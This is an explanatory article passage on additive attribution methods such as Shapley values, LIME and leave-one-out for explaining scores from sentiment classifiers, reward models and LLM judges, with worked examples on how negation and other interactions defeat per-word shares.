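# Additive attribution and compositional meaning in language model judgments

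## How a judge's score is divided among the parts of a text

Additive attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model by assigning one number to each part of the input and treating the output as the sum of those numbers plus a starting value. With text, the parts are usually words and the output is usually a score, such as how favourable a review is or how good an answer is. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from sentiment analysis. A classifier whose average prediction is 0.5 scores the text "Sorry! I wish that went better" at 0.29, and the explanation divides the difference of −0.21 among the words.

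A judge is a model that scores a text. Developers divide the score among the words to find out why the judge gave it, and some training methods use the resulting per-word numbers as rewards for another model. Both uses assume that the score behaves at least roughly like a sum of those numbers.

### Three kinds of judge

A sentiment classifier outputs a probability for each class, such as "positive" and "negative". Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, take the probability of the predicted class as the score to explain. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the logit instead, which is the raw number a classifier computes before it converts its outputs to probabilities. Whether a score is additive can depend on this choice. Suppose a classifier starts from even odds and each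 of two words adds 2 to the log-odds. In log-odds, the two contributions add up to 4. In probabilities, the score goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with one of the words and to 0.98 with both, so the same word adds either 0.38 or 0.10, depending on whether the other word is there.

A reward model is a judge that has learned from human preferences and whose score serves to train another model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes the usual construction. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that outputs a number for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A reward model has a single linear layer in that place, which turns the final internal state h into one number:

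r = w · h + b

Training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of 3 means little by itself. The reward is not additive over words, even though the last layer is linear, because h is a non-linear function of all the words together.

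The third kind of judge is a general language model whose prompt contains the text and a question, such as whether an answer is correct. The model writes its verdict as a word, and the score comes from the probabilities behind that word. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compute

p(YES) = q(YES) / (q(YES) + q(NO))

where q(YES) is the total probability, at the position of the verdict, of all tokens that express a yes, and q(NO) is the same for no. Attribution methods can work with this number or with its logarithm. The written verdict alone carries one bit of it, which is too coarse for attribution: masking a word might move p(YES) from 0.9 to 0.6 (invented numbers) and leave the verdict unchanged. For judges that grade on a scale, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) recommends the mean of the distribution over the possible grades in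 place of the most likely grade.

Reading a verdict from token probabilities is common. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out that the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 computes its headline win rate from the log-probabilities of a single output token. They show that this method fails when the judge would have opened with something other than a verdict, which was the case for 12% to 49% of pairs when three small Qwen3 judges compared answers on a benchmark of technical questions. On 924 such pairs, the researchers took whichever verdict token had the higher logit. This forced verdict reversed 89.7% of the time when they swapped the order of the answers, against 47.5% when they let the judge write out its response. An attribution of the forced score would therefore mostly reflect the order of the answers. Token probabilities can also be uninformative when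 a judge reasons in writing first. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the verdict token only transcribed a decision already made in the written reasoning, so its probability showed little about how close the decision had been.

### Parts, masking and v(S)

Let N be the set of the n parts of a text. A part can be a token, a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. A span is a contiguous piece of the text that has its own share of the score. Masking a part means deleting it from the judge's input or replacing it with a neutral filler. For any subset S of the parts, the coalition value v(S) is the judge's score when only the parts in S remain. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where a coalition of players earns a joint payoff. The score of the full text is v(N), and the score with every part masked is v(∅). A text of n parts has 2ⁿ coalitions, so a twenty-word text has more than a million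 if each word is a part.

The value v(∅) is rarely zero. An empty string is a valid input to a language model, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses the model's output on it as the reference point. Other methods replace the missing parts with a fixed filler, with samples from other data, or with samples that fit the remaining words. These choices change the shares. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Measured from the reference point (0, 0), each input gets a share of 1/2. Measured from (1, 0), the shares are 0 and 1, because only the second input has changed. Both answers are valid. Masking also raises practical problems, since a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the judge's training data.

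### Four ways to compute the shares

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the standard definition of an additive explanation. It is a simple model g that stands in for the judge:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is masked, φᵢ is part i's share of the score, and φ₀ is the starting value. Methods differ in how they find the φᵢ.

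A toy judge from Camburu and colleagues illustrates the differences. It returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. Without "nice" it scores 0.6, without "good" it still scores 0.7, and without either it scores 0. The other words have no effect.

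Leave-one-out masks each part once and records the drop:

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

In the toy review, "nice" gets 0.1 and "good" gets 0, which leaves most of the 0.7 unexplained, because when either word is removed, the other keeps the score high. The shares can also add up to more than the total score. Naudot and colleagues consider two parts that score 1 together and 0 in every other case. Removing either part lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets a share of 1, and the shares sum to 2.

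Gradient times embedding needs no masking. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding eᵢ, and the gradient ∂f/∂eᵢ measures how fast the score f changes as those numbers change. The share is the product of the two:

φᵢ = eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

This estimates, from the slope at the actual text, how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. It is cheap, at one forward and one backward pass for all the tokens together, but the shares are sure to sum to the score only if the judge is linear. Sarpong and Commey give a one-input example of how far off it can be. The function 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, yet its slope at 1 is only 0.034, so an input responsible for the entire output gets almost no credit. (The toy judge is a list of rules and has no gradient, so the method does not apply to it.)

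LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits the additive model to the judge's scores on many masked versions of the text. It chooses the φ values that minimise

Σ π(S) × (v(S) − g(S))² + Ω(g)

where g(S) is the additive model's prediction for the version that keeps S, the weight π(S) is larger for versions closer to the full text, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. A good deal hangs on the weights. If the fit counts all four versions of the toy review equally and has no penalty, "nice" gets 0.4, "good" gets 0.3 and φ₀ is 0.15, which predicts 0.85 for a text that scores 0.7. If the fit ignores the version with both words masked, the shares become 0.1 and 0, the same as leave-one-out.

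The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game, averages over all the situations in which a part could make a difference:

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. Suppose we mask every part, then unmask them one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of part i is the average change in the score when i is unmasked, taken over all n! orders. The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i. In the toy review, if "nice" comes first, it adds 0.7 and "good" then adds nothing. If "good" comes first, it adds 0.6 and "nice" adds the remaining 0.1. The averages are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good".

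Exact computation needs all 2ⁿ coalition values, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about twenty parts. Sampling random orders gives an unbiased estimate. Lundberg and Lee found another route, KernelSHAP, by proving that the Shapley value is itself a weighted linear fit of the LIME kind, without the penalty and with the weights

π(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|))

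where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and for the full text, so the fitted model has to match the judge exactly on those two inputs.

### What the axioms guarantee

The case for the Shapley value over the other methods is that it alone satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every coalition without them get equal shares.
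- Dummy: a part that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if one score is a weighted sum of two others, each part's share in it is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.

Linearity is about adding up scores, and does not assume that the words within a text add up.

The proof of uniqueness shows how joint effects are divided. Suppose a judge outputs 1 when every part in some group T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy condition gives parts outside T a score of 0, and symmetry and efficiency give each part inside T a score of 1/|T|. Once v(∅) is subtracted, any table of coalition values can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of such judges, so linearity determines the scores in every other case. An effect that exists only when a whole group of words is present is therefore divided equally among those words.

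Efficiency ensures that no part of the score is left out or counted twice. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to models that answer questions about images, and relies on this property to split a prediction fully between the question and the picture. The guarantee holds only if the judge always returns the same score for the same input. Naudot and colleagues show that it fails when a language model samples a new output for each evaluation, and that storing and reusing the first result for each coalition restores it.

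Efficiency constrains only the total, so a rule that gave the whole score to the last word of every text would satisfy it. Even with the other three conditions in place, the shares do not determine how the judge would score a shortened text. The toy judge gives 0.7 to "nice" alone and 0.6 to "good" alone. A second judge could give 0.1 to "nice" alone, 0 to "good" alone and 0.7 to the two together. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" under both judges, although the first treats the words as near-substitutes and the second gives a high score only when both are present. Camburu and colleagues make this point about redundant words. They compare Shapley values with the minimal sufficient subset, a set of words that yields the same score by itself but would not if any word were removed. For the toy review, that set contains only "nice".

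Evidence from real reward models supports the same conclusion, though it concerns the layers inside the model and not the words of the text. Because the last layer is linear, Nadaf could write the reward as an exact sum of contributions from the model's internal components. He then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured the change in the reward. Despite summing exactly, the contributions did not predict these changes. Over about 695 pairs of answers per model, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the measured change averaged −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in the other.

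### Compositional without being additive

In semantics, the study of linguistic meaning, the principle of compositionality holds that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts together determine its meaning. This is close to the intuition that a language in which words had no separate contributions would be impossible to learn or understand. The principle helps explain how people understand sentences they have never met before. In *Compositionality*, Nefdt and Potts (2024) work through the example "the kitten sleeps quietly". One function combines the meanings of "the" and "kitten" into the meaning of the subject, another combines the meanings of "sleeps" and "quietly" into the meaning of the predicate, and a third combines the two results.

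The principle leaves open what those functions are. In the formal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), each grammatical rule F for joining expressions has a matching operation G on their meanings m:

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Addition is one possible G, but semanticists mostly propose other operations. Paul Pietroski, for example, proposes conjunction. On another view, which the encyclopedia traces to David Lewis, one part of an expression means a function and the other parts are its arguments, so "conquered Gaul" takes Caesar as input and returns a truth value. A word that means a function has no fixed amount to contribute, because its output depends on its input. Meaning can therefore be fully compositional without being additive.

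Additive attribution also ignores grammatical structure. "The kitten sleeps quietly" has fifteen non-empty subsets of words. Seven of them are units in Nefdt and Potts's analysis: the four words, the two phrases and the sentence. The other eight include fragments such as "the quietly", and the Shapley formula gives a fragment the same weight as a phrase of the same length.

None of this proves that a given judge's score is non-additive. Compositionality is a claim about language, and a crude classifier might do little more than count pleasant and unpleasant words. But Nefdt and Potts write that modern language models seem to arrive at partial compositional analyses just from training on large amounts of text, so a judge built on such a model probably learns rules of combination that are not sums. Mosca and colleagues call it an oversimplification to measure the effect of each word of a text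 individually. In the review "The film was not bad," for example, "bad" on its own counts against the film, "not" is neither praise nor blame until it negates something, and the faint praise comes only from the two words together.

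## What a single number per word leaves out

"Not bad" and its counterpart "not good" are short enough to work through in full. Suppose a sentiment judge gives the following scores, all of them invented, on a scale where 0 is neutral:

v(∅) = 0 and v(not) = −0.2

v(good) = 1 and v(not good) = −1

v(bad) = −1 and v(not bad) = 0.5

The words of "not good" can be unmasked in two orders. If "good" comes first, it adds 1, and "not" then moves the score from 1 to −1, a change of −2. If "not" comes first, it adds −0.2, and "good" then moves the score from −0.2 to −1, a change of −0.8. Each word's Shapley value is the average of its two changes, which is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1 for "good" and (−2 − 0.2)/2 = −1.1 for "not". The same steps for "not bad" give −0.15 for "bad" and 0.65 for "not". Leave-one-out uses only the change each word makes when it is unmasked second.

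| Word | Score alone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" in "not good" | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| "not" in "not good" | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2 |
| "bad" in "not bad" | −1 | −0.15 | 0.7 |
| "not" in "not bad" | −0.2 | 0.65 | 1.5 |

The word "good" has a large effect on this judge in both orders, but in opposite directions, so someone who sees only the 0.1 could conclude that it has almost no effect. The share of "not" goes from −1.1 in the first phrase to 0.65 in the second, although the score of "not" on its own is the same.

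Leave-one-out gets the direction right for the full phrase, since adding "good" to "not" lowers the score. But its shares sum to −2.8 for a text that scores −1, and to 2.2 for one that scores 0.5.

### Pure interactions

If the two words of "not good" simply added up, the phrase would score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It scores −1, and the difference is the interaction:

v(not good) − v(good) − v(not) + v(∅) = −1 − 1 + 0.2 + 0 = −1.8

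For "not bad" the interaction is 1.7. The idea extends to groups of any size. The pure interaction d(T) of a group T is what remains of v(T) after subtracting the pure interactions of all the smaller groups inside it, including the empty one. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend and mathematicians the Möbius coefficient. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, give the explicit form, in which the sum runs over every subset R of T:

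d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R)

For a single word, d(T) is the word's score alone minus v(∅). The definition can also be inverted, so the score of any masked version is the sum of d(T) over all groups T fully present in it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) calls this the exact additive decomposition. Every judge is therefore additive if groups of words count as parts alongside single words, but there are 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one.

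The equal division of joint effects, which follows from the Shapley axioms, reduces this to n numbers:

φᵢ = Σ d(T) / |T|, summed over every group T that contains i

In "not good", each word therefore gets half of −1.8 on top of its own score. That gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1, as before. Leave-one-out gives each word the full −1.8, so its shares overshoot the total by that amount.

Negation gives no reason to divide the interaction equally. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the shares still sum to the total under any other division, provided that the weights within each group are non-negative and sum to 1. One could assign the whole interaction to "not". In "not good", "good" would then keep its 1 and "not" would get −2, while in "not bad", "bad" would keep its −1 and "not" would get 1.5. This is closer to how a grammarian would describe the phrases, with an adjective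 that has a stable value and a word that reverses it. However, this division violates the symmetry condition, and someone has to decide beforehand which word in each group receives the interaction.

### Different judges with the same shares

As with the toy review, more than one judge can have the same Shapley values for "not good", and here one such judge has no interactions between the words. It scores "good" at 0.1, "not" at −1.1 and "not good" at −1. Its Shapley values match the first judge's, although the first judge scores "good" alone at 1.

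These two belong to an infinite family. For any number t, a judge with

v(good) = 0.1 + t, v(not) = −1.1 + t and v(not good) = −1

has the same Shapley values, because the interaction is −2t and half of it cancels the t in each word's own score. The additive judge has t = 0 and the original one t = 0.9. At t = −0.5, "good" scores −0.4 by itself, so a word with a positive share can even be one that the judge counts as unfavourable.

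Longer texts leave more room for this. Apart from v(∅), a ten-word text has 1,023 pure interactions but only ten shares. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe choosing an attribution rule as choosing how to summarise 2ⁿ coalition values in n numbers. The uneven division above has the same problem, because an additive judge with 1 for "good" and −2 for "not" would get the same shares as the original judge under that rule.

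*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) comes close to proving that a judge built on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, cannot be additive. A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that sum to 1. If the input is "perfect" repeated any number of times, the average stays the same and so does the output, whereas an additive model would add the weight of "perfect" each time. The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token stands. The paper therefore also tests ordinary models with positional embeddings, trained on artificial texts whose true log-odds were a sum of word weights. Their outputs for repeated "perfect" were still almost constant.

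Their theorem concerns additivity over all possible sequences, so a transformer could still happen to be additive on the four versions of one phrase. Ruling out t = 0 would also leave every other value of t possible. Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two numbers, a value (its effect when alone) and an importance (its weight relative to the other tokens). When they removed up to ten random tokens from a sentence, this model predicted the new score with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor. However, it does not solve negation, because its prediction is a weighted average of the token values, and no weighted average of 1 and −0.2 equals −1.

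### Keeping only the positive interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, rewrite the Shapley value so that the interactions become visible. They start from the interaction of two parts i and j when the parts in some set T are already present:

Iᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the amount by which the presence of j changes the effect of i. The Shapley value is then

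φᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅) + Σ Iᵢⱼ(T) / (n × C(n − 1, |T|))

where the sum runs over every other part j and every set T that contains neither i nor j. The first two terms are the part's individual effect, and the rest is a weighted sum of interactions. For two words the only weight is 1/2, which gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for "good" once more.

Negative interactions push a share below the individual effect, and Chang and colleagues argue that this undervalues important parts. Their example has eight players, each present (1) or absent (0):

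f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Player 8 can bring in 7 and player 4 only 4, yet player 8 has the lower Shapley value, 10/4 compared with 13/4, because its contribution is more redundant. In a quarter of all orders, player 8 comes before the other three in its group and adds 7. In the rest, one of them has already brought in 6, so player 8 adds only 1. Its average is (7 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 10/4. Player 4's rivals bring in less, so it adds 4 in a quarter of the orders and 3 in the rest.

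Saturation has a similar effect. If a sigmoid function squashes a sum of evidence into a range with an upper limit, a strong word added late may barely change the output. In an example with two sigmoids, the player with the largest input weight, 7, gets an attribution of 2.51, while a player with a weight of 2 gets 3.73. Using log-odds avoids the squashing in a judge's last step, but doesn't remove the effects of redundancy or negation.

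The remedy is to replace each negative Iᵢⱼ(T) in the formula with zero. Chang and colleagues call the result Aggregated Positive Interactions. It gives player 8 a value of 7 and player 4 a value of 4. If no interaction is negative, it equals the Shapley value.

The method's values no longer satisfy efficiency, the requirement that they sum to the function's output. In the max example, every interaction is zero or negative, so each player gets its individual effect, and the eight values sum to 32 although the function's output is 11. Computing interactions also takes about n times as much work as computing individual effects. The researchers reduced this work by estimating the interactions from gradients, but on an image classifier the method still took around 55 seconds for every ten random orders, and they needed about thirty orders for a stable result.

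Discarding negative interactions makes the attribution of negated phrases worse. In "not good" the interaction is −1.8, so the rule discards it and returns 1 for "good" and −0.2 for "not". These numbers make the phrase look mildly favourable and omit the interaction that explains its score. In "not bad" the interaction is positive, so the rule leaves the Shapley values unchanged. The result also depends on which way the scale runs. If the judge measured how negative a text is, all the signs would flip and the rule would keep the interaction in "not good". Chang and colleagues warn that discarding negative interactions can misrepresent a variable's influence where a fall in the output carries meaning, as in regression. The warning applies to reward models, because a fall in their score carries meaning too.

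The evidence on text is thin because the researchers showed only a few sample passages and did not measure performance. They used BERT, an earlier language model, trained to classify film reviews, and marked the top 20% of tokens in each passage. In one negative review, the Shapley estimates picked out only "hardly be", while the new rule did better by picking out all of "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The researchers did measure performance on images, where their method needed on average 203 of 400 image patches to reproduce a classifier's output closely, and the three alternatives needed between 272 and 343.

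### Shapley residuals

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) keep the Shapley value unchanged and measure what it misses. The four versions of "not good", with each word present or absent, can be drawn as the corners of a square. Each edge represents adding one word and is labeled with the resulting change in score. The two edges that add "good" are labeled 1 and −0.8, whereas an additive judge would give them the same value.

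The method fits a set of coalition values for "good" alone, whose changes should match the judge's on the edges that add "good" and be zero on the edges that add "not". An exact match exists only if "good" has no interactions. Otherwise the method uses the least-squares fit, whose value for the full text is the Shapley value of "good". The errors left on the edges are the Shapley residual. For "good", the fit is off by 0.45 on each of the four edges, so the residual's length (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) is 0.9, half the size of the interaction. The additive judge has the same Shapley values but a residual of 0, so the residual distinguishes the two judges.

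With more parts, residuals also show where the interactions are. Kumar and colleagues compare two models:

f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

At the input (1, 1, 1), with averages of zero as the reference, every variable has a Shapley value of 1 in both models, but in f₂ raising x₂ changes the output twice as fast as raising x₁. The residuals of f₁ are all zero. In f₂, x₂ and x₃ are the only variables with non-zero residuals, and their residual as a pair is zero, so they interact only with each other.

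The same thing happens in a trained model. Kumar and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For one reading, the light level raised the prediction by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.04, which makes the light level look irrelevant, but a large residual marks such cases.

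The exact calculation requires every coalition value, which limits it to 20 or 30 variables. A sentence may fit within that limit, but a page fits only if each variable is a whole sentence. The residual of 0.9 also shows only that "good" interacts with something, not whether the interaction reverses or reinforces its effect. Kumar and colleagues concede that people may find residuals as hard to interpret as Shapley values.

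### Impossibility results

The additive twin of the "not good" judge is a constructed case, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a twin always exists for a broad class of methods and models, and that it can differ in just the respect a user cares about. The theorem applies to every method that is both complete (another name for efficient) and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's share depends only on its own function. Shapley values meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference point to the input.

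The theorem treats interpretation as a test. A user sees the shares for one input and must decide between two hypotheses about what the model does when a single feature changes a little, for example that the output rises or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user gets it right under each hypothesis, for the least favourable model. The result is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

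and a coin flip already achieves equality. The proof shows that for any share and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Shares depend on the model's outputs at the reference point as well as near the input. One can therefore alter the model far away from the input until the share takes any desired value, without changing anything nearby.

This describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the share was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both. Plain gradients and LIME could do better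 on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The theorem does not carry over directly to masked text, because it assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and a word is either present or masked. The simpler argument from counting applies to masked text instead. The theorem applies more directly to methods that work on embeddings, which are continuous. It also allows exceptions. The shares are reliable if the model is known to be linear, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the question precisely and then query the model directly, as many times as needed to answer it.

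*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that if equally good models can rank correlated features differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is a problem when comparing explanations across retrained versions of a reward model, but less of one when explaining a single fixed judge.

### In defence of the average

None of these results shows that the Shapley value is calculated incorrectly. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. A sensible way to divide the profit is by how much each person adds on average over all possible groups of colleagues. The 0.1 for "good" is a correct average of this kind, and would be wrong only if read as something else, such as the effect of deleting the word.

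A Shapley value near zero can be misread as showing that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew this conclusion about eligibility rules and patients' survival. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) recounts the wider dispute, including a finding by Kaur and others that many professional data scientists misinterpret Shapley values. Chen and others replied in 2020 that the general approach is sound, and that users have to work out which version of the Shapley value suits their problem.

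The average can also include information that other explanations omit. Camburu and colleagues describe a judge that adds up the sentiment about each aspect of a beer and caps the total at 1. A review that calls the appearance "amazing", the smell "good" and the taste "bad" scores 1, because the last two cancel. The minimal sufficient subset contains only "amazing" and "appearance". The Shapley values include 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad", which at least shows that both words matter to this judge. For this reason, Camburu and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of explanation together.

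But the average is only as meaningful as the masked versions that go into it. Another of the paper's judges scores only the smell and attaches each sentiment word to the nearest aspect. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3 because of "peculiar", but the Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". When "Tastes" is masked, "horrible" attaches to the smell, so "Tastes" gets a positive value for preventing a misreading that only masking could cause.

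The defence therefore applies to people who want to divide a score among the words and accept basing that division on an average over all masked versions. An editor deciding whether to cut "good" from "not good" needs a different number, v(not) − v(not good) = 0.8, and can get it by having the judge score the shortened text.

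## How negation, concession, irony and conditionals change a part's effect

When a word's share looks wrong, the judge's score may not fit what the text means, or the shares may misrepresent how each part affected that score. Suppose a sentiment judge ignores "not" and scores both "good" and "not good" at 1. (This value is invented, as are the judge scores in the other worked examples below.) The shares of 1 for "good" and 0 for "not", with no interaction, describe the judge accurately, but its score for "not good" is wrong. The earlier judge scored "not good" at −1, which fits the phrase's meaning, but its Shapley values were hard to interpret.

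Comparing the judge's score for the full text with a human reader's verdict shows whether the judge misread the text. Removing a part and comparing the change in score with that part's share shows whether the share accurately represents the part's effect in this text. An additive explanation can pass this second check only because the judge misread the text.

### Negation

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The plot is not clever but the acting is good", the scope of "not" includes "clever" but excludes "good", so a judge needs the sentence's structure to know which words interact. Adding one word can change the scope. "Not good" is criticism, but "not only good" introduces further praise, because the negation now applies to "only".

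A negated word is usually weaker than the word's opposite. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* sets out the linguist Laurence Horn's account of why. Literally, "John is not kind" covers everything from indifference to meanness. Listeners often strengthen it to "John is rather mean", but the speaker can cancel that inference by adding that John isn't mean either. *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics* (Gotzner, Solt and Benz, 2018) showed that people strengthen some negated adjectives more than others.

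Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, tracked people's interpretations of negated adjectives over time. Their 78 participants read phrases such as "really not good" and moved a mouse cursor to rate them on a scale such as bad to good. About half a second after the adjective appeared in a negated phrase, the cursor first drifted towards the adjective's own side. From 700 milliseconds it moved towards the opposite side, but it stopped short of where people placed the opposite adjective. A second group of 55 people gave the same result.

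How much a negator changes a word's sentiment depends on both the word and the negator. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, asked people to pick the most positive and most negative of four terms at a time, and turned the choices into scores from −1 to 1 for 3,207 words and phrases. A negator lowered the score of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised that of negative words by 0.791. "Will not be" shifted a word's score by 0.41 more than "never" did. These ratings fit neither of the two rules often used in sentiment software, which were to reverse the sign of a word's score or to move the score a fixed distance towards the other pole.

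No single number for "not" can be right across texts, even for a judge whose scores match people's. Suppose such a judge scores "not" alone at 0, and adding "not" lowers the score of any positive word by 0.926. The Shapley value divides that drop equally, so "not" gets −0.463 and the adjective loses 0.463. A positive adjective that scores 0.9 alone would keep a share of 0.44, even though the whole phrase scores almost zero. One that scores 0.4 alone would get a slightly negative share.

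Many models often fail to process negation correctly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., October 2026) reports tests with pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and the same question with "not". The 105,048 examples cover factual, logical and visual questions. When models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer under negation 37.4% to 71.1% of the time, depending on the model. The figure was 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is its developer's strongest model. When models did change the answer, they nearly always stayed in the right category, such as by replacing one city with another. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

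Questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" are rare in ordinary use, and they don't concern sentiment. *NegT2IBench* (2026) is closer to judging because it has vision-language models check whether pictures meet stated requirements. Putting the negative requirements in negated form lowered six judges' agreement by 7.8 to 18.8 points. A judge that understands negation should change its answer whenever a requirement changes from affirmative to negated. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of items and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%. Automatic similarity and reward scores did worse. Their rank correlation with the reference ranking (100 is perfect) ranged from 20.5 to 49.1 for prompts with one affirmative requirement, and from −22.2 to 20.7 for prompts with one negated requirement.

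*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy on sentences with identical meanings varied greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix such as "un-" or the word "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation. In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025), three of the models struggled to distinguish plain negation from double negation. After "no guest arrived", a following "she" has nobody to refer to, but after a denial that no guest arrived, "she" can refer to the guest who did. People also found double negation harder than plain negation, but stayed reliably above chance.

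#### What happens inside the model

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues explain in *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026) why a model can respond to "not" and still answer wrongly. They gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong continuation. The models preferred the right one in only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of affirmative ones. Yet adding "not" shifted the relative scores in the right direction in more than 95% of pairs.

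The cause was the attention heads, which carry information between token positions. Some heads in the middle-to-late layers promoted words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the negation. When the researchers stopped late attention from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%.

The share attributed to "not" can have the right sign even when the judge reaches the wrong verdict. If "good" scores 1, "not" scores 0 and "not good" scores 0.4, "not" gets a share of −0.3. The judge still scores "not good" as positive, so the negative share doesn't show that it handles negation correctly.

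Zhou and colleagues also traced how the correct reading arises in two of the models. Early layers copy information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Attention in the middle layers then carries a combined representation to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. For "not gas", this representation promotes "solid". In more than 80% of examples, the words that the attention outputs promoted most included some related to the meaning of the negated phrase. The researchers found direct suppression of the original concept in just over 30%. They conclude that models mainly construct a meaning for the negated phrase and only secondarily suppress the original concept.

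Yoon and colleagues instead conclude that negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer, strengthens those that represent its category, and activates neurons that promote an alternative, such as Paris among capitals. These neurons promote similar candidates whatever the original answer was, so the model does not use that answer to determine what to exclude. The model fails when it suppresses the original answer too weakly, or when the candidate these neurons promote is the answer to be avoided. One head normally directed over a third of its attention to the words that identify the answer. Negation cut this to 8.6% when the model succeeded but only to 17.2% when it failed. Training that requires a larger correction when the model is more confident raised the rate of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on the dataset used for training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the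 other five.

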